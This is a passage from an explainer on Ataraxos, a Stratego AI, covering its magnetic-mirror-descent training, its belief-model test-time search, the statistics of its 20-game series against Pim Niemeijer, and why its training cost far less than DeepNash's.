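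Luck is another reason to take small steps late in training. The calculations above use exact average scores, but a program learning Stratego has to estimate them from games that either side may win by chance. If it changes its policy a lot after a small batch of games, it will partly be learning from luck. This hardly matters early on, because the policy is so poor that almost any real improvement is bigger than the noise. Later improvements are small, and large steps based on noisy estimates could undo them.

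Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to get from the compromise to a true Nash equilibrium. One gradually reduced both α and η while keeping the reference fixed. The other kept α and η constant and let the reference trail behind the current policy, which is closer to how DeepNash was trained. Both worked in four small games, and the final policy was good without any averaging.

### What the proof covers

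The convergence proof applies directly to games in which each player makes a single choice, such as rock-paper-scissors. It also covers games with many moves, but only for a version of the method that treats a player's whole plan for the game as one mathematical object and uses a special measure of the difference between plans. That version is impractical for Stratego because a complete plan would need an entry for every situation a player could face.

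A program with a neural network would more naturally apply the rule separately at each decision, using the estimated value of each available move. Sokota and colleagues have no proof that this version converges, but they tested it on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and a tiny form of Hex with hidden moves. It converged in all four games, though the largest, Leduc poker, has only 9,300 points at which the game is not yet over. The proof for the other version also assumes exact scores.

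The experiments were still encouraging. In the four games, magnetic mirror descent matched or beat the original form of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a standard way of solving small games with hidden information, though an improved form, CFR+, did best overall. CFR keeps a running record, for every decision in the game, of how much better each move would have done than the moves actually played. Magnetic mirror descent was also much faster than an earlier method by Perolat and colleagues on which DeepNash's training builds. In Leduc poker, the earlier method reached an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 rounds, and magnetic mirror descent reached the same level in fewer than 1,000.

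### Tests with neural networks

Methods that work with a table of every decision often fail with neural networks, which have to generalise from positions they have seen to new ones. Sokota and colleagues therefore trained networks to play two larger games, a 3×3 form of Hex and a form of tic-tac-toe, both with hidden moves. They could not easily calculate exploitability in games this large, so they estimated it by training a new opponent against each finished policy for 10 million steps and measuring how much that opponent won.

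By this measure, magnetic mirror descent did much better than *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO did not reliably improve with training. Magnetic mirror descent also beat *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), which learns replies to the average of its own past policies. This comparison has two weaknesses. A trained opponent may miss a flaw that the best possible opponent would find, and the researchers tuned α and η for their own method but left PPO and NFSP on their default settings.

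The later comparison by Rudolph and colleagues dealt with the first weakness and reduced the second. Their software calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes, even though the five games have roughly 6 to 27 million information sets each. The three policy-gradient methods that did best were magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a relative of PPO called phasic policy gradient. For all three, Rudolph and colleagues started their search for good settings from the reward for randomness that had worked for Sokota and colleagues, so PPO's poor results in 2022 were probably due to its settings.

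The three methods limit the size of each change in different ways, but the differences had little effect on the results in these games. A Stratego program might therefore do well with any of several similar rules.

The comparison also included more elaborate remedies for cycling, which did worse. NFSP came close to the policy-gradient methods in a few cases. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) builds a collection of policies by repeatedly training a new one to beat the best mixture of those it already has. In one form of Hex, it found an exact equilibrium from some random starting points but failed from others with the same settings, and it did badly in three of the other games. ESCHER, a method based on CFR, was not competitive in any of the five games. However, Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method from each of these families, and PSRO has many newer variants.

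In matches between the trained policies, the three policy-gradient methods beat or matched all the others. Rudolph and colleagues trust exploitability more than these results, because in games with hidden information, policy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

### What is known about the Stratego training

Ataraxos probably learned by a method close to magnetic mirror descent. Sokota led the work on both, and the reported schedule fits the theory. The lecture notes also mention an unusual optimiser with several "reverse KL" terms. PPO in its original KL form uses KL(π_t, π), in which the old policy supplies the weights. The two penalties in magnetic mirror descent use the opposite order, as in KL(π, π_t), so the reverse KL terms suggest that Ataraxos's rule has the same two penalties.

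The notes are too hurried to settle the matter. They also list "minimizing entropy" (reducing randomness) among the ingredients, whereas the 2022 method rewards randomness when the reference policy is even-handed. The attendee may have misheard, or the Stratego version may differ from the published one. Neither the notes nor the news reports give the values of α and η or make clear whether the reference policy stayed fixed.

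Four of the people behind Ataraxos (Farina, Kolter, Sokota and Vinitsky) also worked on the comparison of policy-gradient methods, so the small-game evidence and the Stratego result come from overlapping groups of researchers. Their use of a fairly simple training method in Stratego was consistent with that comparison's findings.

No theorem guarantees that the method finds an equilibrium in Stratego, because the proof requires exact scores and complete plans, and Ataraxos had neither. The evidence that its training worked is how strong it had become after 163 million games of self-play, which would be unlikely if its policy had been swinging between extremes like the one in the first table. But a program can play very well and still have settled some distance from equilibrium, as the compromise policies do in the doubled game. Ataraxos's strength in matches also comes partly from looking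 ahead before it moves, which DeepNash doesn't do.

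## How does it choose a move when it cannot see the opponent's pieces?

Before each move, Ataraxos looks ahead from the current position and adjusts the probabilities its move network gives, a technique called *test-time search*. Popular Science reported in 2022 that the DeepNash team had written that it was "not possible" to use existing search methods in Stratego, whether from games like chess or from games with hidden information. "This is one of the things that we did figure out how to do," says Gabriele Farina, the Ataraxos paper's senior author, in an Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot.

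Ataraxos saves computation mainly by planning only for the pieces it actually has, whereas a poker program plans for every hand it could be holding.

### How poker programs look ahead

Suppose a poker program holds two aces and is deciding whether to bet. As in the bluffing game in section 1, the value of a bet depends on what the program would do with weaker hands, so it has to plan for those too, even though it knows it doesn't have one. A typical search goes roughly like this:

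1. List every hand that each player could hold, with its probability given the betting so far.
2. Treat the rest of the hand as a smaller game, called a *subgame*, that starts from this list.
3. Solve the subgame, which means finding good policies for both players with every hand on the list.
4. Use the part of the solution that applies to the hand the program actually holds.

Step 3 is manageable with hold'em's 1,326 possible hands. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that the method divides its computing time among all these hands, so each gets a smaller share as hidden information grows. If the players had no public information, the "subgame" would be the entire game, and searching would save nothing.

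Stratego is close to that extreme. The list of possible enemy setups is far too long to store at the start of a game, and it is still long near the end. Suppose the opponent has ten hidden, unmoved pieces left: four Bombs, two Miners, the Flag, the Marshal, a Colonel and a Scout. They can be arranged in 10! ÷ (4! × 2!) = 75,600 ways, 57 times the number of hold'em hands. The program would also need to list every arrangement of its own pieces that the opponent considers possible. Farina told Zewe that poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting".

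### Sampling the hidden pieces

The Ars Technica report and the attendee's notes on Sokota's lecture, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, give the same outline of what Ataraxos does instead:

1. A *belief model*, a neural network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are, produces a sample of plausible arrangements.
2. For each arrangement, the program tries out candidate moves. After each one, the move network plays both sides for a set number of moves.
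3. The program averages the results for each candidate move across the arrangements.
4. It uses the averages to adjust the move network's original probabilities, and chooses a move on that basis.

The attendee worked out the details from the Ataraxos paper and described them tentatively, especially the last step. Neither account gives the number of arrangements, the length of the play-outs or the size of the adjustment.

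In an invented example, Ataraxos has a Miner next to an enemy piece that has never moved and must be either a Bomb or a Captain. The opponent has three hidden Bombs and four hidden Captains left, so counting alone gives a 3 in 7 chance of a Bomb, or about 43%. But a Captain might well have moved by now. If a Captain on that square would have stayed still half the time, the four Captains count as two, and the probability of a Bomb rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%, leaving 40% for a Captain.

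The belief model learned from examples to guess pieces from how they had moved, so nobody has to write down how often Captains stay still. Self-play can supply huge numbers of these examples because the computer running both sides has a record of every piece. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) says that earlier belief models, including the one in Ataraxos, learned to produce samples for a fixed policy, which means they estimate what the hidden pieces would be if the opponent followed that policy.

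A program may not need such careful estimates. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) compared two ways of representing hidden pieces. One used constraints to rule out impossible arrangements, and the other extended this by also estimating probabilities. In two games, general-purpose game-playing programs did about equally well with either. But those probabilities were built on the constraints, whereas Ataraxos's belief model also uses the opponent's behaviour as evidence. A strong Stratego player can probably learn more from that evidence than a general-purpose program could.

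A belief model also has to guess the pieces together. Suppose the enemy Marshal is equally likely to be either of two unknown pieces. A program that guessed each piece separately would create a board with two Marshals a quarter of the time and a board with none another quarter. Kubicek and colleagues deal with this in their own belief model by generating the hidden history one action at a time, with each guess depending on the ones before it. The accounts of Ataraxos don't explain how its model keeps its guesses consistent.

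### Comparing the moves

Back on the board, suppose the play-outs give the following values, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Attacking a Bomb is worth 0.2, because the Miner removes it and opens a path. Attacking a Captain is worth −0.3, because the Miner is lost. Retreating is worth 0.05 in either case. The averages are:

Attack: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0

Retreat: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05

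Retreating comes out slightly ahead. Attacking would be better only if the probability of a Bomb were above 0.7.

With a small sample, the program can easily rank the moves in the wrong order. If it drew only ten arrangements, there would be a 17% chance that eight or more contained a Bomb, which would make attacking look better. With 100 arrangements, the chance of this mistake falls below 2%. Real play-outs are noisier because the same arrangement can lead to different results.

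In the play-outs that Sokota and colleagues describe, the trained policy plays both sides and must choose each move using only the information available to the player whose turn it is. An older method, *Perfect Information Monte Carlo*, also samples the hidden pieces, but its basic form analyses each sample as though every piece were face up. Blüml et al. (2023) adapted this method to replace the tree search in an AlphaZero-like program for games with hidden information.

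The basic method can badly overrate a position. With the pieces face up, the Miner would attack in every sample with a Bomb and retreat in every sample with a Captain, for an average of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. No real player could achieve that, because the player controlling the Miner cannot tell the two cases apart. A program that used this figure would also assign no value to sending a Scout to identify the piece, because the calculation treats its identity as already known.

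### Why not always play the move with the best average?

Retreating is worth 0.05 against the opponent's current way of playing. But if Ataraxos always retreated in such positions, an opponent who noticed would no longer need Captains to protect that part of the board. They could leave Bombs there and use the Captains to attack elsewhere, and retreating would then be worth less than it was in the play-outs.

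In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an opponent who plays rock 33% of the time, paper 34% and scissors 33% is scissors, which wins an average of 0.01 points per game. But a program that always played scissors would lose a full point per game as soon as the opponent switched to rock. Kubicek and colleagues observed this in an experiment. They started with a policy close to equilibrium but with a small bias, and let the program keep improving its replies to that policy. As the program came closer to the best reply, it became much easier to exploit.

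A safer approach is to treat the averages as a reason to adjust the trained policy. The plain updating rule from section 3 does this by multiplying each move's probability by e^(η × average) and rescaling. Suppose Ataraxos's move network attacks with the Miner 60% of the time and retreats 40%. Attacking has an average of 0, so its weight stays at 60. With a step size η of 10, the weight for retreating becomes 40 × e^0.5, or about 66. After rescaling, the program attacks 48% of the time and retreats 52%. Other step sizes give these results:

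| Step size η | Attack | Retreat | Average score if the opponent doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 60% | 40% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 48% | 52% | 0.026 |
| 50 | 11% | 89% | 0.045 |
| Always play the best average | 0% | 100% | 0.050 |

A larger step gains the program more against an opponent who doesn't change, but also makes it more predictable. Magnetic mirror descent, the rule that Ataraxos's training probably resembled, adds a pull towards a reference policy. With a 50–50 reference and a pull of strength α = 0.1, a step of 10 would leave the probability of attacking at 48.8% instead of 47.6%.

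Errors in the belief model are another reason to keep the step small. The 0.6 in the example depends on Captains staying still half the time, which may be true in self-play but not of a particular person. If this opponent's Captains stayed still only a quarter of the time, the piece would be a Bomb with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. Attacking would then be worth 0.075, and the search would have shifted probability towards the worse move. Ataraxos can't correct such an error by studying its opponent from one game to the next. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the match, describes it as playing a fixed strategy throughout.

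Search alone can create a similar mismatch. A belief model trained on games without search describes how the pieces would be arranged if both players followed the original policy. Once search changes the program's moves, the positions it reaches are not quite the same as before, and past moves no longer mean quite the same thing. Kubicek and colleagues warn that the resulting errors could build up over a long game.

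### Search as one more step of training

The adjustment in step 4 has the same form as a training update, and Sokota and colleagues built a theory on this similarity. They call a search method *update-equivalent* to a learning method if, in every situation, it plays each move with the probability that the learning method would give that move after one more update.

In principle, that extra round changes the policy in every situation in the game. But the update in one situation depends only on the current policy and the average results of the moves available there, so the program can calculate the change for its current situation and ignore the others. An update-equivalent search can therefore spend all its computing time on the pieces the program actually has. A poker program can't do this when it solves a subgame, because the right policy for one hand depends on the new policy for all the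 others.

Sokota and colleagues prove that, as the number of play-outs grows, the search comes as close as desired to the exact update. (This assumes that the arrangements come from the correct probabilities, which a trained belief model only approximates.) How much good the search does then depends on the learning rule:

- If the rule always chooses the best average, the result is an ordinary *Monte Carlo search*. Repeating its updates leads to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can go round in circles when information is hidden.
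- The multiplying rule from the Miner example, known as *mirror descent*, never makes the players' average result worse in fully cooperative games if the step is small enough. In competitive games it can still go round in circles, as it did in section 3.
- Magnetic mirror descent damps the circling, although Sokota and colleagues had only experiments, and no proof, for the version that updates each decision separately.

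Kubicek and colleagues cite a newer proof by Kalogiannis and Farina that extends convergence guarantees to policies of this kind. But proving that repeated updates eventually reach an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a single update, based on sampled boards and a trained belief model, will make a program harder to beat.

Kubicek and colleagues state that Ataraxos used the update-equivalence framework and that its search simulates a single policy-gradient step. This fits the lecture notes, which describe the final adjustment as some kind of magnetic mirror descent.

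### How well one step works

Before Ataraxos, the best evidence for the framework came from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Sokota and colleagues trained a policy by self-play and a belief model to go with it. For each move, their search drew 10,000 samples from the belief model, which took about two seconds.

In the usual version of Hanabi, with five cards per player, searching raised the average score from 24.24 to 24.62. Two methods that plan for every possible hand, as poker programs do, scored about the same but were slow. One scored 24.61 and took 450 seconds per move, and the other scored 24.62 and took 180. Small differences in average score can mean noticeably more perfect games. In an earlier study of Hanabi, going from 24.53 to 24.61 raised the share of perfect games from 71.1% to 75.5%.

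With seven cards per player, there are too many possible histories to list. Here the one-step search raised the average score from 23.66 to 24.28, while the best of the older methods reached 24.18 and took at least 100 seconds per move. Most of the older methods started from a different trained policy of almost exactly the same strength. The step size also mattered, since very small steps missed most of the possible improvement and very large ones could make the program play worse than without search.

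Hanabi is an easier test in one respect, because nobody is trying to exploit the players. After its update, the search could always play the most likely move, which an opponent might exploit in Stratego.

Sokota and colleagues therefore also tested magnetic mirror descent search on the small hidden-move versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe from section 3. They started with a policy that moved at random and sampled at most ten possible positions per decision. Search lowered estimated exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. One adjustment per move helped a great deal, but less than training did. A policy trained for 10 million steps scored 20 in Hex and 15 in tic-tac-toe without any search.

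They also added search to a policy trained for 1 million steps. Search tended to improve the policy's match results. They did not report whether it also made the policy harder to exploit, which is the more relevant question for a program like Ataraxos, whose policy is already excellent before it searches.

### Taking more than one step

Making only one adjustment limits both the damage and the benefit a search can bring. In August 2026 Kubicek and colleagues proposed that the program keep training during the game. For several seconds before each move, it plays games against itself from sampled versions of the current position and updates its network many times. The researchers restore the original network after each game, because changes made for one position tend to worsen the policy in others.

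Taking many small steps is risky because they add up to a large one. In the Miner example, five steps of size 10 have the same effect as one step of size 50, which reduces the chance of attacking to 11%. Further steps would bring it close to zero. The researchers tried two safeguards.

One is a fixed pull towards the original policy. With a pull of strength 0.1 towards the Miner's original 60–40 policy, attacking would never settle below 47.6%, however many updates the program made. Kubicek and colleagues prove a limit on the harm when a program retrains for the whole game under such a pull. If the original policies have exploitability ε, the largest payoff is R and the strength of the pull is α, the new exploitability is at most:

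ε + R × √(4ε ÷ α)

This limit is reassuring only if the original policy is extremely good. With R = 1 and α = 0.2, the strength used in the experiments, an exploitability of 0.01 could rise to 0.46, and one of 0.0001 to 0.045. The limit can also fail when the program retrains for only part of the game and keeps the old policy for the rest.

The other safeguard, a *gadget game*, comes from poker. The program adds a hypothetical choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame. They can play on, or stop and accept the result they could have expected against the original policy. An opponent whose hidden arrangement does better against the new policy will play on, so the program gains nothing by improving against likely arrangements at the expense of unlikely ones. If the subgame is solved exactly, the new policy is never more exploitable than the original.

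That protection can also block improvements. In a coin game that Kubicek and colleagues use, the second player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the first player tries to match the choice. The first player wins 1 point if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, the first player chooses heads two thirds of the time and averages 0.67 points whatever the opponent does. Suppose the program is the first player and initially chooses heads half the time, which averages 0.5 points against heads and 1 against tails. Moving to equilibrium would raise its guaranteed average from 0.5 to 0.67 but lower its average against tails from 1 to 0.67, so the gadget game prevents this change.

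Kubicek and colleagues compared both approaches with the one-step method on three small games: Leduc poker, a bidding card game called Goofspiel, and a tiny version of Battleship. Every method made weak policies less exploitable. With the strongest policies, there was little room for improvement, and the gadget method made the program slightly more exploitable in Leduc poker and Goofspiel. The researchers suspect that the gadget method had too little time to reach a solution and that sampling errors added up.

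Exploitability cannot be computed exactly for larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, so the researchers played matches against the original policy without search. The searching program had 10 or 30 seconds per decision, and its opponent spent the same amount of time on further ordinary training. All the new methods did better than the one-step search. In Battleship, the one-step search brought only marginal gains, while the new methods could raise the win rate to more than 80%. The one-step search had the same amount of time, but could use it only to improve its averages before making a single adjustment.

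Ataraxos might therefore be stronger if it took more than one step. But Kubicek and colleagues did not test their methods on Stratego, and they trained the policies for their large games for only 72 hours on one graphics processor. Their results in the small games suggest that a program with a better policy gains less from extra steps, and that these steps could even make it easier to exploit.

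## How did it do against the best human players?

Ataraxos played 20 online games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion from the Netherlands. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against people who challenged it at the 2025 World Championship. Based on these results, Ataraxos is very likely stronger than any human player, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### The series against Pim Niemeijer

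Niemeijer shares the record for most world championships with at least one retired player. AtaraxosAI also credits him with 15 Dutch national titles, two online world titles and more than 600 weeks (over 11 years) as the top-ranked player, all records. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls him "the best Stratego player ever".

Ataraxos used the same strategy throughout the series, and Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him. A fixed strategy can still choose moves at random, as Blue's does in the bluffing game, so Niemeijer couldn't count on winning twice with the same sequence of moves. But he could look for habits, such as a threat the program tended to answer badly, and keep exploiting any he found. A human opponent would eventually have noticed and changed strategy. Vincent de Boer of the DeepNash team considered this a large handicap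 for Ataraxos.

News reports differ on how much time Niemeijer had between games, which affected how much he could learn. InternetUA reports that the series lasted three weeks, or about one game a day. Montoro (2026), in *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, writes instead that Niemeijer had three weeks to prepare. Both may well be describing the same three weeks. InternetUA's version fits better with AtaraxosAI's account, in which Niemeijer could search for weaknesses during the series. None of the three accounts gives the time limit for a move or explains whether he could practise against the program beforehand.

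### How large was the margin?

Counting each draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 17 points out of 20, an *effective win rate* of 85%. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, converts such a score into a difference in strength. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Turning the formula round gives the lead that corresponds to a score of 85%:

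d = 400 × log₁₀(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 301

Ataraxos therefore played about 300 Elo points better than Niemeijer. DeepNash achieved almost the same score on Gravon, 84%, but it played a range of the site's members, while Niemeijer has the best record in the game's history.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the result. Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games that did not end in a draw. If the two players had been equally good, its chance of winning at least 15 would have been about 1 in 3,900.

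Sixteen decisive games are too few to measure Ataraxos's lead precisely. Winning 15 of them gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 69.8% to 99.8% for its long-run win rate in decisive games. At the lower rate, it would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least this well, and at the higher rate, only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. If a fifth of games continued to end in draws, these rates would correspond to effective win rates of about 66% and 90%, or leads of roughly 115 and 380 Elo points.

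Counting draws differently changes the numbers but not the conclusion. Even if every draw counted as a loss for Ataraxos, 15 wins in 20 games would give an interval of 51% to 91%, and the lower end is still just above the 50% expected in an even match.

Niemeijer's own results help show how unusual Ataraxos's 85% score against him is. He won the 2010 world championship in Maastricht with six wins and four draws, an effective win rate of 80%, according to 24oranges' *Netherlands wins world champion Stratego*.

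AtaraxosAI calls the margin unprecedented at the highest level of human play and cites Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up. Roelofs says strong players have to take risks to win, which keeps the margins between them very thin. A player with good reasons to attack an unknown piece may still run into the Marshal.

If luck alone decided half of the games that weren't drawn, and the stronger player won the rest, even a perfect player would win only 75% of them and would have about a 6% chance of winning 15 or more out of 16. The series is therefore evidence that luck decides fewer than half of the games between players this far apart in skill. Top human players may have thin margins against each other mainly because they are similarly skilled.

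### Why the games are not independent trials

The confidence interval is calculated as if the chance of a win were the same in every game and no game affected the next. This fits Ataraxos fairly well because its strategy never changed, but it doesn't fit Niemeijer, who could learn from each game and try something different in the next.

If Niemeijer did learn, 85% is an average of a higher score early in the series and a lower one later. If Ataraxos had won the first 15 games and then had its four draws and one loss in the last five, its score would have fallen from 100% to 40%, probably because Niemeijer had found a weakness. If the same five games had come first, Ataraxos would have finished with 15 wins in a row. The final score would be the same, but Ataraxos would have much better prospects in a twenty-first game.

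In such a short series, only a striking pattern would be convincing evidence that Niemeijer was learning. If the results fell in random order, all five games Ataraxos failed to win would come in the second half 1.6% of the time, so that pattern would be good evidence. At least four of the five would come in the second half 15% of the time, so that could be a coincidence. Niemeijer could have improved gradually without the results showing it clearly.

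Learning also makes the results of consecutive games more alike. If Niemeijer tried a new plan for several games, they would tend to go well or badly together, so they would provide less information than the same number of independent games. Seven wins in eight independent games, for instance, would give a 95% interval of 47% to 99.7%, which includes an even match. An accurate interval for the series would probably be wider than the one for 16 independent games.

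Niemeijer's chance to learn matters more for judging the size of Ataraxos's lead than for judging who was stronger. If it had any effect, it should have helped him, and he still won only one game. The series was too short to show how Ataraxos would do against someone who had spent months looking for its weaknesses.

### The games at the World Championship

Ataraxos faced a wider range of people in its 40 games at the 2025 World Championship. InternetUA describes the opponents as participants who had challenged the program, so these were not tournament games. It doesn't name them or report whether the two games Ataraxos failed to win were losses or draws. The effective win rate was 95% if both were losses and 97.5% if both were draws.

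| Result | Effective win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Niemeijer series, low end of the interval | 66% | 115 |
| Niemeijer series, actual score | 85% | 301 |
| Niemeijer series, high end of the interval | 90% | 380 |
| Championship challengers, if the other two games were losses | 95% | 512 |
| Championship challengers, if the other two games were draws | 97.5% | 636 |

If the 40 games are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the share Ataraxos would win outright is about 83% to 99%. The main uncertainty is who the challengers were. Volunteers for games against a famous program may include title favourites as well as curious players. One very strong player might also have played several games.

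The two sets of results are consistent with each other. Taken at face value, they imply that Niemeijer was between 210 and 335 Elo points above the average challenger, so he should score between 77% and 87% against such players. He scored 80% in Maastricht, which is within that range. This is only a rough check, because the Maastricht figure comes from ten games played 15 years earlier against a different field.

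### How Ataraxos plays

AtaraxosAI has put the Niemeijer games online as videos, sorted into wins, losses and draws but without written commentary. The Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot links the program's style of play to its ability to look ahead. The scores can't confirm this, because they don't show how Ataraxos would have done against Niemeijer without looking ahead.

The match results don't show how much of Ataraxos's advantage comes from bluffing. Farina makes the broad claim in MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play* that "machines are far better at bluffing than humans", but Ataraxos could also have beaten Niemeijer by judging more accurately which pieces were Bombs, choosing better setups, or making fewer mistakes late in long games. To find out whether it bluffed better, someone would have to go through the games and compare, for example, how often each player chased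 a stronger piece with a weaker one and how often the bluff worked.

Niemeijer drew four of his ten games in Maastricht, but only four of his 20 against Ataraxos. The difference in strength may be part of the reason, since a much stronger player can more often turn a small advantage into a win. Niemeijer may also have taken more risks once he was behind in the series.

### Is it superhuman?

AtaraxosAI calls its program the first superhuman Stratego AI. "Superhuman" usually means better than every human, so the claim depends on whether Niemeijer is a good stand-in for the best human players.

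Niemeijer was not the reigning world champion when *Nature* published the results. Sem van Geffen had won the title in Leiden about two months earlier, according to Omroep Brabant's *Sem (22) is wereldkampioen Stratego* (2026). But a tournament is short and Stratego involves a lot of luck, so the strongest player doesn't always win. Niemeijer's career record is better evidence of his overall strength, though it can't show that he was at his best during the series.

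Even if another player is now stronger than Niemeijer, that player would have to score about 85% against him to match Ataraxos, based on the Elo estimate, or about 66% at the low end of the interval. Given Roelofs's remark about thin margins, 85% is very unlikely for any human, but 66% is easier to imagine, at least over a short series.

A weaker player might also have a style that troubles Ataraxos, since results in games with hidden information don't always follow the players' order of strength. This is less of a concern because Ataraxos won all but two of its 40 championship games. It would probably have won fewer if a common human style worked well against it, but a rare style could still have gone untested.

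It therefore seems justified to call Ataraxos "superhuman". DeepMind had much weaker evidence when it announced that DeepNash had mastered the game. Farina evidently didn't consider DeepNash superhuman, since he told MIT News that Stratego was possibly the only classical game in which major efforts had failed to produce superhuman play.

Niemeijer, who holds the best human record, scored 15% against Ataraxos. An equilibrium policy that moved first in half the games would average at least 50%, so, allowing for luck, he fell at least 35 percentage points short of perfect play. This supports the LessWrong commenter who suspected that top Stratego players were far from the limit of the game. Superhuman play can also be far from perfect, and this result sets no upper limit on how much better than Ataraxos a player could be.

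The small size of the competitive Stratego community may explain part of that gap. Van Geffen's father and brother were both world champions before him, according to Omroep Brabant. Three champions from one family would be much less likely in a game with thousands of professionals.

### Authors and dates

Six researchers from four universities wrote the *Nature* paper. Sokota was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, Hengyuan Hu was at Stanford, and Zhiyuan Fan and Farina were at MIT. The other two were Zico Kolter and Eugene Vinitsky. Zewe describes them as graduate students at New York University, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Kolter has long been a professor at Carnegie Mellon and Vinitsky is a professor at New York University.

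The championship games took place in 2025 and the team released a preprint that November, but many people first heard of Ataraxos in October 2026. AtaraxosAI's archive doesn't date the Niemeijer series, but the score was public by May 2026, when MIT News included it in a profile of Farina, four months before the *Nature* paper came out in September.

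## Why did it cost so little to train?

The computing used to train Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, according to the French news report *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026). The Ataraxos team estimates that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, at least 375 times as much. Most of the difference seems to come from Ataraxos needing far fewer games. Each game was also cheaper because of newer chips and a very fast *simulator*, the program that keeps track of the board and applies the rules.

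### The figures

According to an Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot, Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), and its belief model trained for another four days on four more, for a total of 128 GPU-days. DeepNash trained on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for two to three months, or about 61,000 to 92,000 chip-days.

Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself. According to InternetUA, Ataraxos's developers estimate that DeepNash played about 34 times as many, which would be 5.5 billion. The DeepNash paper supports this figure. Perolat and colleagues updated their network 7.21 million times using 768 games each time, which also comes to about 5.5 billion.

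| | Ataraxos | DeepNash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 163 million | 5.5 billion | 34 |
| Chip-days | 128 | 61,000–92,000 | 480–720 |
| Computing cost | under $8,000 | $3–4.5 million | at least 375–560 |
| Cost per thousand games | under 5 cents | 54–81 cents | at least 11–17 |

The DeepNash column is less certain than the Ataraxos one. Perolat and colleagues don't state how long the training took or which generation of chip they used, and they count "nodes", which the Ars Technica report treats as single chips. If a node was half a chip or several chips, the chip-days and the cost would change in proportion.

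### What the $8,000 covers

Ataraxos took 128 processor-days to train, or 3,072 processor-hours, so its $8,000 cost comes to $2.60 per processor-hour. DeepNash's estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million comes to about $2.03 per chip-hour at both ends of the range. The team evidently multiplied the chip-hours by a single hourly price, and the range reflects only the uncertainty about whether training took two months or three.

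The $8,000 is probably also a rental price for the final training runs alone. It comes to $500 for each of the 16 GPUs, which is too little to buy them. It wouldn't cover many failed runs either. If it covered ten runs of the same size, the rental price would be 26 cents an hour per GPU, about an eighth of what the team assumed for DeepNash's older chips.

Researchers rarely find good settings for a training method on the first try, so the whole project may have used several times as much computing as the final runs. Salaries would add far more. A few months' pay for one graduate student is more than $8,000, and six people wrote the paper. But the DeepNash estimate leaves out the same expenses, so the comparison is reasonably fair unless one team needed many more trial runs than the other.

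Only Ataraxos has the expense of searching during play. The news reports don't give the time or hardware this takes. An average game has about 380 moves, of which Ataraxos would make about 190. If one GPU searched for ten seconds per move, the 60 games against Niemeijer and the championship challengers would have required about 32 hours of search and cost around $80.

If Ataraxos had searched like this during training, at ten seconds per move for both sides, the 163 million games would have taken one GPU almost 20,000 years. In the actual training run, each GPU played about 17 games a second, or less than a fifth of a millisecond per move. Ataraxos therefore almost certainly played its training games with little or no search, unlike AlphaZero, which looked ahead before every move.

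The low cost also makes the training easier to check. AtaraxosAI's archive of the Niemeijer games links to the team's code. If the code includes everything needed for training, another group could repeat the run ten times for about $80,000, less than 3% of the lower estimate for training DeepNash once. The repeats would show whether the method reliably produces a program this strong or the team got lucky.

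### How a fast simulator helps

In self-play, the network takes a position and gives the probability of each move. The simulator then makes the chosen move, settles any battle, records which ranks the players have revealed and works out the next player's legal moves. The new position goes back to the network, and the cycle repeats until the game ends.

GPUs can do the same calculation on thousands of positions at once, which makes them ideal for neural networks. Game simulators have traditionally run on ordinary processors (CPUs), as DeepNash's did. A CPU handles far fewer boards at a time, and positions have to be transferred between the CPU and GPU on every move, so the expensive GPU can be idle most of the time.

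Suppose a GPU takes 1 millisecond to choose moves in 1,000 games, and a CPU then takes 9 milliseconds to update the 1,000 boards. Each round takes 10 milliseconds, and the GPU is idle for 90% of it. A GPU twice as fast would only cut the round to 9.5 milliseconds. If the GPU could also update the boards itself, in 0.1 milliseconds, the round would take 1.1 milliseconds and training games would finish about nine times as fast. Choosing moves would then take up nearly all of the round, so making the board updates another ten times faster would shorten it by only 8%.

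Samuel Sokota and Gabriele Farina wrote a Stratego simulator of this kind, which runs millions of moves per second on GPUs. One reason was that academic researchers "don't really have access to an entire field of GPUs," as Farina told Ars Technica. Stratego suits the approach because every board is the same size and follows the same simple rules, so a GPU can store many boards as grids of numbers and update them together.

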